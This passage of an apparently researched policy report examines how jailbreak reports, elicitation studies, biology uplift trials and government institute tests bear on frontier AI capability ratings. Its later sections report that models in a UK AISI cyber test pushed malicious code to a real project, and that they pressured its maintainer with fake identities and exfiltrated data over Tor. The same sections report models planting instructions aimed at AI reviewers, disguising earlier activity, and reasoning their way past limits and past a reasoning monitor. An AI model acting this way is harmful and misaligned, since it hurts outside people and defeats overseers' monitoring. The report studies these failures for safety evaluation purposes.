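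Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the capability gain is zero, they skip the other scores and classify the report as informational.

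Anyone using this scale has to consider what the model can do, which they might not do with an ordinary bug report. But they compare the model with the tools attackers already have, not with its official rating. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The finding would have been severe then, if no other tool could make it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

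Scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond what other available models offer is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to fix it, but it can hide errors in developers' capability ratings. Suppose researchers discover that models from five companies can all write exploits that their developers thought they couldn't. Each discovery could score zero for capability gain because the other four models offer the same help, even though all five ratings may be too low.

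### Common forms and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed broader reforms. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every affected company, because a weakness in one model often exists in others.

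Longpre and several of the same colleagues have since built an open-source reporting system called FLARE-AI. Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. They answer early questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, along with CERT and MITRE, two American organisations that coordinate work on security flaws. Longpre and colleagues say that several of these organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to it.

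FLARE-AI accepts reports of hazards that have not yet harmed anyone, so the score of 45 would qualify. The researcher would no longer have to guess which form to use, but her report would still reach the developer through its existing software connection or email address. Someone there would have to recognise the report's significance and pass it to the evaluators. Researchers have tried prototypes using real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage.

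Coordination between developers still depends mostly on the person who finds the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models may have the same weakness. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies but asks them not to reveal anything about the flaw in its own systems until Anthropic agrees in writing. A researcher who discovers that new agent software greatly improves one company's model may therefore have to test the other companies' models and report to each company separately.

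Legal protection matters because research on dangerous capabilities can look like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

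In January 2026 HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer researchers legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research and extends similar protection to work on AI safety. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers still need to check each company's terms.

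Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some legal protection, compared with 18% of those that did not. But the protection may not cover capability research. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its bounty policy when looking for vulnerabilities, and it alone decides who qualifies. Since the policy excludes model behaviour, someone who tests Claude's hacking ability cannot be sure the promise applies.

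### User complaints and incident databases

Ordinary users produce far more evidence than researchers, but in a less useful form. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company collects user feedback, studies usage logs and monitors social media and reports from trusted partners. It uses what it learns to improve its models and products, but does not connect this information to its choice of dangerous-capability tests.

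Public databases gather accounts of harm from many companies' systems. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, where reviewers examine and label each one. The database covers discrimination and misinformation as well as security failures. Piao and colleagues collected 1,130 incidents from it for the period up to December 2024 and linked 320 to companies in their study. Most of the public incidents concerned harmful content, but the companies' policies mainly addressed technical flaws.

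The database depends on what people notice and choose to submit, so its totals do not measure how often AI systems fail. Reviewers can check an account against other reports, but they normally lack the developer's logs and may not know which version of a model was involved. An evaluator could still use a cluster of similar cases to choose what to test. No major developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the database this way.

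User complaints have led to new tests at least once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging harmful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release and gave the positive results more weight. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded agreeable answers and so contributed to the problem that user feedback later helped expose.

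OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to block a launch over behavioural problems even if the other results were good. It published flattery scores when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Early measurements in ChatGPT showed 69% less flattery among free users than with the latest version of GPT-4o. Many users still preferred GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers after protests against its removal. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

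OpenAI responded quickly to the complaints partly because anyone could recognise the problem in an ordinary conversation. But few users could tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus was better than its developer had believed, and those who could might not report it. The withdrawal also concerned how GPT-4o behaved, so OpenAI did not need to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

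### Too many reports

Developers have good reason to fear that wider channels would bring in many poor reports, especially now that people can generate them with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI, and requires finders to provide a working demonstration.

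That requirement filters out guesses without banning AI tools. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports and that its engineers use its models to reproduce flaws and test fixes. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that language models could also grade submissions against fixed criteria, so that companies could open their programmes to more people.

Reading reports also takes much less time than running evaluations. If a developer received 3,000 reports a year and spent 20 minutes on each, reading them would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. The developer could then reserve full tests for the few reports that gave a score, a model version and enough detail to repeat what the reporter did.

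These filters suit software flaws better than capability findings. A researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw cheaply, but may need thousands of dollars of computing power to show that a model is better at hacking than its developer believes. If staff have never accepted a capability finding, an automated grader that learns from their past decisions will probably reject the next one.

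## When should a published study change a released model's rating?

If a developer overlooks a researcher's capability finding during triage, the researcher can publish it instead. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer may have to update its Model Report if a study casts serious doubt on its earlier evaluations. But many studies test another company's model, an older version, or tasks far easier than those a capability threshold describes, so the developer still has to work out what the result means for its own model's rating.

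Elicitation studies improve an existing model's performance with better tools, prompts or extra training, so they bear on the capability determination. Studies of new uses show that a model can do something harmful that its developer had not tested for, which may reveal a gap in the framework or the safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. They bear on the capability determination if the threshold concerns how much a model helps people, as OpenAI's High biological threshold does. Otherwise, they bear on the overall risk assessment.

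### Getting more out of an existing model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how far people can improve a finished model. They looked at methods such as web browsing, better prompts, and software that chooses the best of many answers. For each method, they estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. A method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computing power.

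Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These are rough estimates, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, and many of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task. They too recommended a safety margin.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 measured performance gains on particular models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) compared published hacking scores with what later teams achieved, to show how far early tests had fallen short. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had less than $36 worth of computing time to improve its own performance. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared six models on office work in simulated workspaces, with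 and without scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model). In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model built the scaffolding for a weaker one. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for the same models with different scaffolding.

| Source | Model | Tasks | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | GPT-4o | Hacking puzzles | 40% | 92% |
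| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 36 hacking puzzles from the same collection | 58% | At least 81% |
| *ClawsBench* | Best five of six models | Office work | 0–8% | 53–63% |
| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | GPT-5.4-mini | Four reasoning benchmarks | 49% on average | Near the maximum on several tasks |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering | 34% | 54% |

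The GPT-4o result is a clear case of underestimation. One team reached 92% after five weeks of work, so the earlier score had depended heavily on the testers' methods. The rise in *ClawsBench* is larger but less alarming, because a competent evaluator would not base a rating on the lower score. Without scaffolding, the models lacked basic information about how to work in the simulated workspace, and many runs ended within three steps.

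A gain therefore counts against a rating only if the study's baseline resembles the developer's own test. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI had allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts at each hacking task, and Anthropic had allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. Neither had let the model revise its own prompts after a failure or train on its own successes. Part of the gain in the experiment came from repeated attempts, a benefit the developers' scores already included. But revising the prompts worked better than trying again, and the developers' tests would not have measured that extra gain.

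Small computing budgets are another common cause of low scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave released models much larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). On 12 expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a software engineering test whose usual budget was already large, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the test did not reach their limit. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a developer that uses the same small budget for each generation may underestimate its latest model the most.

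Developers sometimes get more out of a model than outsiders do. In the survey, developers' published scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2% to 4% higher than the best results with open-source scaffolding. But these were software engineering scores, which help to sell a model. Developers have less commercial reason to work hard for a high score in hacking or virology.

A developer can try hard to find a model's maximum capability and still miss it. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It conceded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that specialised hacking software, or combining gpt-oss with other models, might have raised its performance further.

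Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", which would pay outsiders to get the best possible performance out of a model. They tried the idea in a hacking competition with $7,500 in prizes, where four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. One team had spent 17 hours on its 19-puzzle agent and another about 500, so the puzzles were probably too easy to separate them. In a harder competition, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the organisers' own best agent solved only five. The organisers had not designed theirs to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A developer's testers could make a similar mistake and conclude that the low score reflects a limit of the model.

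AI may reduce the effort needed for elicitation, as the automatically built scaffolding for GPT-5.4-mini suggests, although careful human engineering still worked better on some of the tasks. But AI does not always improve elicitation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve an agent's scaffolding after a series of failures. The model made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

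### Uses that developers had not tested

*BypassGym*, published in November 2026, tests how well agents can evade the security software that protects individual computers, a task similar to one the Russian espionage group's agents carried out. When the researchers supplied expert knowledge, agents using the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM succeeded often: DeepSeek in 17 of 18 runs and GLM in 15. Without it, DeepSeek succeeded in 13 and GLM in nine.

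The lower figures matter more for a rating because they show what the models can do without that help. Evading security software is only one step in an attack, so the result isn't enough to show that any model has crossed a threshold. It is still a good reason for other developers to run the same test on their own models and check that their safeguards cover such requests.

Neither model's developer appears to have responded publicly in the few weeks since publication. A developer cannot add safeguards to copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded, so a higher rating would mainly affect how the developer releases later versions.

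Developers responded collectively to another possible use in July 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which discusses connecting AI agents to specialised biological software. The combination may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined the agent and the software separately. Another company may have made the software, possibly after the agent's release, so the agent's developer could rate its own model carefully and still overlook the risk. This is mainly a problem for frameworks that treat each model as a separate product. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary, and its paper does not establish whether any company has retested a particular model.

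### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest uplift trial in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

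Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who had AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

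So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

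AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

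Models of the same generation looked much more useful in a study of computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a model can give good written answers without enabling a novice to do the physical work. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

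Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so skilled users might have got more help. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information. That would be a concern about the safeguards even if the laboratory trial had shown conclusively that the models gave no practical help.

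The trial's null result applies to novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. Later models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, such as wrong DNA sequences, and people may get better at using them. So the result is no reason to lower OpenAI's High biological rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the control group's 6.6% success rate is still a useful baseline for later trials.

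Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Some attackers would have more expertise or better tools than the participants, and 40% of the participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves.

A study can lower people's estimates of risk even when they read it cautiously. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After 65 of them learned the results and saw one another's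 forecasts, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged.

Lowering a model's safeguards would require stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and Anthropic said it had released the model with stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The trial did not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success, so the reason for that precaution remains.

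Trials like this take too long to fit between the end of a model's training and its release. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's leaders, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The post proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each. This trial cost $1.9 million, and the post suggests that companies could share the cost of future ones. If a trial showed that a released model needed stronger safeguards, the developer could add them, provided it still controlled access to the model.

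### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Outside researchers can also check a developer's claim that its model is unusually dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. Some critics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests.

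Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some critics had used results from an earlier version of the model, which scored close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models already scored near the maximum. Epoch AI did not run the benchmarks itself, and some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the review is not fully independent of the developers.

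The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious new flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the rise may partly reflect the extra spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a data transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools. The security company AISLE reported that some small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

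The review supports Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but weakens the claim that the model is a large advance in finding them. That is not a reason to rate Mythos Preview lower. If older models could already find many of the same flaws, their developers may have rated those models too low.

An outside review can also criticise a developer's evidence without adding new test results. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this conclusion and pointed out that most of it depended on evaluations with perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The small number of experts is a reason to be less confident in Anthropic's conclusion, but it does not show that the model is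 more capable than Anthropic believes.

### How much weight a study deserves

A study is most useful if it tests the version of the model that the developer is reconsidering. The confusion over Mythos Preview shows how much the version can matter. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A claim that AI cannot do something may therefore be true only of an old model.

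Others, including the developer, also need enough detail to repeat the test fairly, and many papers don't provide it. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on.

Realistic conditions matter because an easier task can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In many hacking puzzles, an agent can start again after every mistake, while a real system may lock it out. As with misuse reports, comparing the model with existing tools often matters more for judging the overall risk than for setting the rating.

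A gain also matters more when the model was already close to a threshold. A 40% improvement would take the hypothetical hacking model from 20 tasks to 28, still below its alert threshold of 30. The same improvement would take a model that had solved 30 tasks to 42, above the score of 40 at which the developer had promised a closer look.

The table applies these criteria to the self-improvement experiment and the laboratory trial.

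| Criterion | Wei and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | One exact version of Qwen | Many models from three developers; participants could switch between them |
| Reproducibility | Public code, with less than $36 of computing | Plan registered in advance and blind assessment, but slow and expensive to repeat |
| Realistic conditions | Puzzles from a competition for high school students | Real laboratory work, but with materials supplied and some tasks simplified |
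| Comparison with existing tools | None; the baseline is the same model | A control group with internet access |
| Distance from the threshold | Far below OpenAI's High threshold | Directly relevant to help for novices, but too imprecise to settle the question |

The Qwen experiment should not by itself change any model's rating, because the puzzles were too easy. But other developers can try the same method on their own models for very little money. If a model close to a threshold improved as much as Qwen did, that result could justify a higher rating.

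The laboratory trial is much closer to what a biological threshold describes, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one model. It supports a somewhat lower estimate of the risk from novices using mid-2025 models, without showing that any of those models was below the threshold. Developers could learn more from the next trial by deciding beforehand which results would change a rating. The forecasters did something similar when they estimated that a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

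## What follows when a government institute tests a released model?

Academic researchers and private firms usually test a released model through access its developer sells, or choose one whose weights they can download. Government institutes can often get more access, since developers may show them a model before launch and switch off its safeguards for them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Both test frontier models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, and need the developer's consent to do so unless the weights are public. CAISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still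 called the US AI Safety Institute.

### What the institutes can get and what they cannot demand

UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, as part of what it calls an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic. It can also test released models in a form that customers can't buy. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says that as a "trusted testing partner" the institute can disable the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. For a later investigation, its researchers could read the full written reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

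Governments also employ people with security clearances, who can compare a model's advice on weapons or hacking with classified knowledge that a developer's own testers may never see. But an institute may be unable to publish the details, so outsiders have to take part of its judgement on trust.

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, repeat a test or change a rating, but the European AI Office can legally demand access. The US government has stronger powers, such as the power to impose export controls, which it used on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but CAISI does not have them.

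Voluntary access also has gaps. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK institute's technical report on its most serious case, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspected that training had rewarded the model for reasoning its way towards finishing a task. They could not test this properly because they lacked information about how Anthropic trains its models.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

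In late July 2026, about seven weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It did 122 runs across seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. Each model had to find a protected piece of data, called the flag.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models open internet access to download tools. It had not told them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly forbade the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried that solution anyway in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

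In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The institute had no system for watching the runs live. It discovered the problem on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour.

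The institute acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs where it could have solved the task as intended.

The public could not use Mythos 5 in this configuration, so the test revealed little about the protections customers encounter. It was much better evidence about the model's alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. That evidence also matters for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model.

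### Was it an honest mistake?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model had misunderstood, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident.

A model can handle only so much text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

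The researchers started the model from each edited summary, then either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator generated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did reached the real internet.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every such replay ended with the model sending malicious code.

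These results are strong evidence that the model did not simply misunderstand. It had the relevant information and could draw the right conclusion from it when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion during the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 faulty arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the year 2026 was a sign of an invented world, although Anthropic had released the model that June.

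Every faulty argument favoured continuing. Mythos 5 produced more such arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They concede that they relied heavily on the model's own words, which they could not verify.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. However, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

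### Newer models and the effect of being tested

The replays all started from one incident, so the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises that might lead a model to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
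|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
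| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it identified no practical way to do so, so it might behave worse if an attack were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may instead have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

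Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day as AISI's report. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer models did much better. They disagree mainly about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

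Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. In September, while assessing four similar incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This makes the explanation plausible, but biased reasoning is only one cause of an attack, and the experiment does not show how much of the fall in attacks came from training.

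Other results suggest that the problem persists in the newer models. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two newer models had rates of 1% or less in AISI's 100 exercises, but both often attacked in AISI's replays of the original incident. Their behaviour evidently depends heavily on the situation, so none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

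### What Anthropic reopened

Anthropic reopened its assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour. In the safety document issued with the model, the company had rated the alignment risk "very low", as Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a correction on 25 June. It had also judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although the limit on Opus 4.8's runs may exaggerate the difference.

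On 4 August, the day AISI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was still analysing the case on 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its assessment appeared 80 days after the disclosure and 87 days after AISI discovered the problem.

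In that assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise. In five of them, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the review.

Besides the UK test, three of Anthropic's own incidents led to the reassessment. Anthropic had announced them on 30 July, five days before AISI's disclosure. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on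 what they wrote.

Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In response to the evidence about Mythos 5, it has added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to its pre-release testing of later models.

In its own incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, but in the UK runs an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to help others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

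Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new capability determination in response to the incident. Its policy has no cyber threshold, and because the attack failed, it was weak evidence that earlier tests had underestimated the model's abilities.

The UK test did not show whether the safeguards on released models work, because AISI had switched off the classifiers. Anthropic studied that question using its own incidents and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three it examined in depth. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A model's faulty reasoning can therefore also weaken a safeguard, and Anthropic is working to make such monitors more robust.

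The UK test may have been among the incidents that led Anthropic to raise part of its overall risk assessment in August, but the two organisations did not publish their detailed findings until October. Anthropic's policy requires the next Risk Report by February 2027, and the company could use it to explain whether those findings affect the risk further.

### How other developers have responded

OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. OpenAI had much less to explain because the model took only two unsanctioned actions, both in one run. AISI also used what it had learned from the released models to test their successor, GPT-6 Astra, and in September published a separate report on whether that model would carry out similar attacks.

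A government test can also provide evidence about capability. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI reported results for a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that this version solved one cyber range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

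The tests supported the limits Anthropic had already placed on access to Mythos Preview. They did not require a new rating under Anthropic's policy. They also do not show that Anthropic had underestimated the original version, because AISI was testing a different one.

CAISI needs no permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result is evidence about safeguards and does not show that DeepSeek's models were more capable.

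DeepSeek does not appear to have published a reply, and CAISI had no power to require one. DeepSeek could change only later versions, so the evaluation may have been more useful to companies and agencies deciding whether to use the models than to DeepSeek itself.

### Does voluntary access lead institutes to soften their findings?

An institute that needs a company's permission for its tests has a reason not to embarrass the company. The company could refuse access to its next model, offer it too late for thorough testing, or keep the classifiers on during tests. The institute might soften the wording of its report or delay it until the company is ready to respond.

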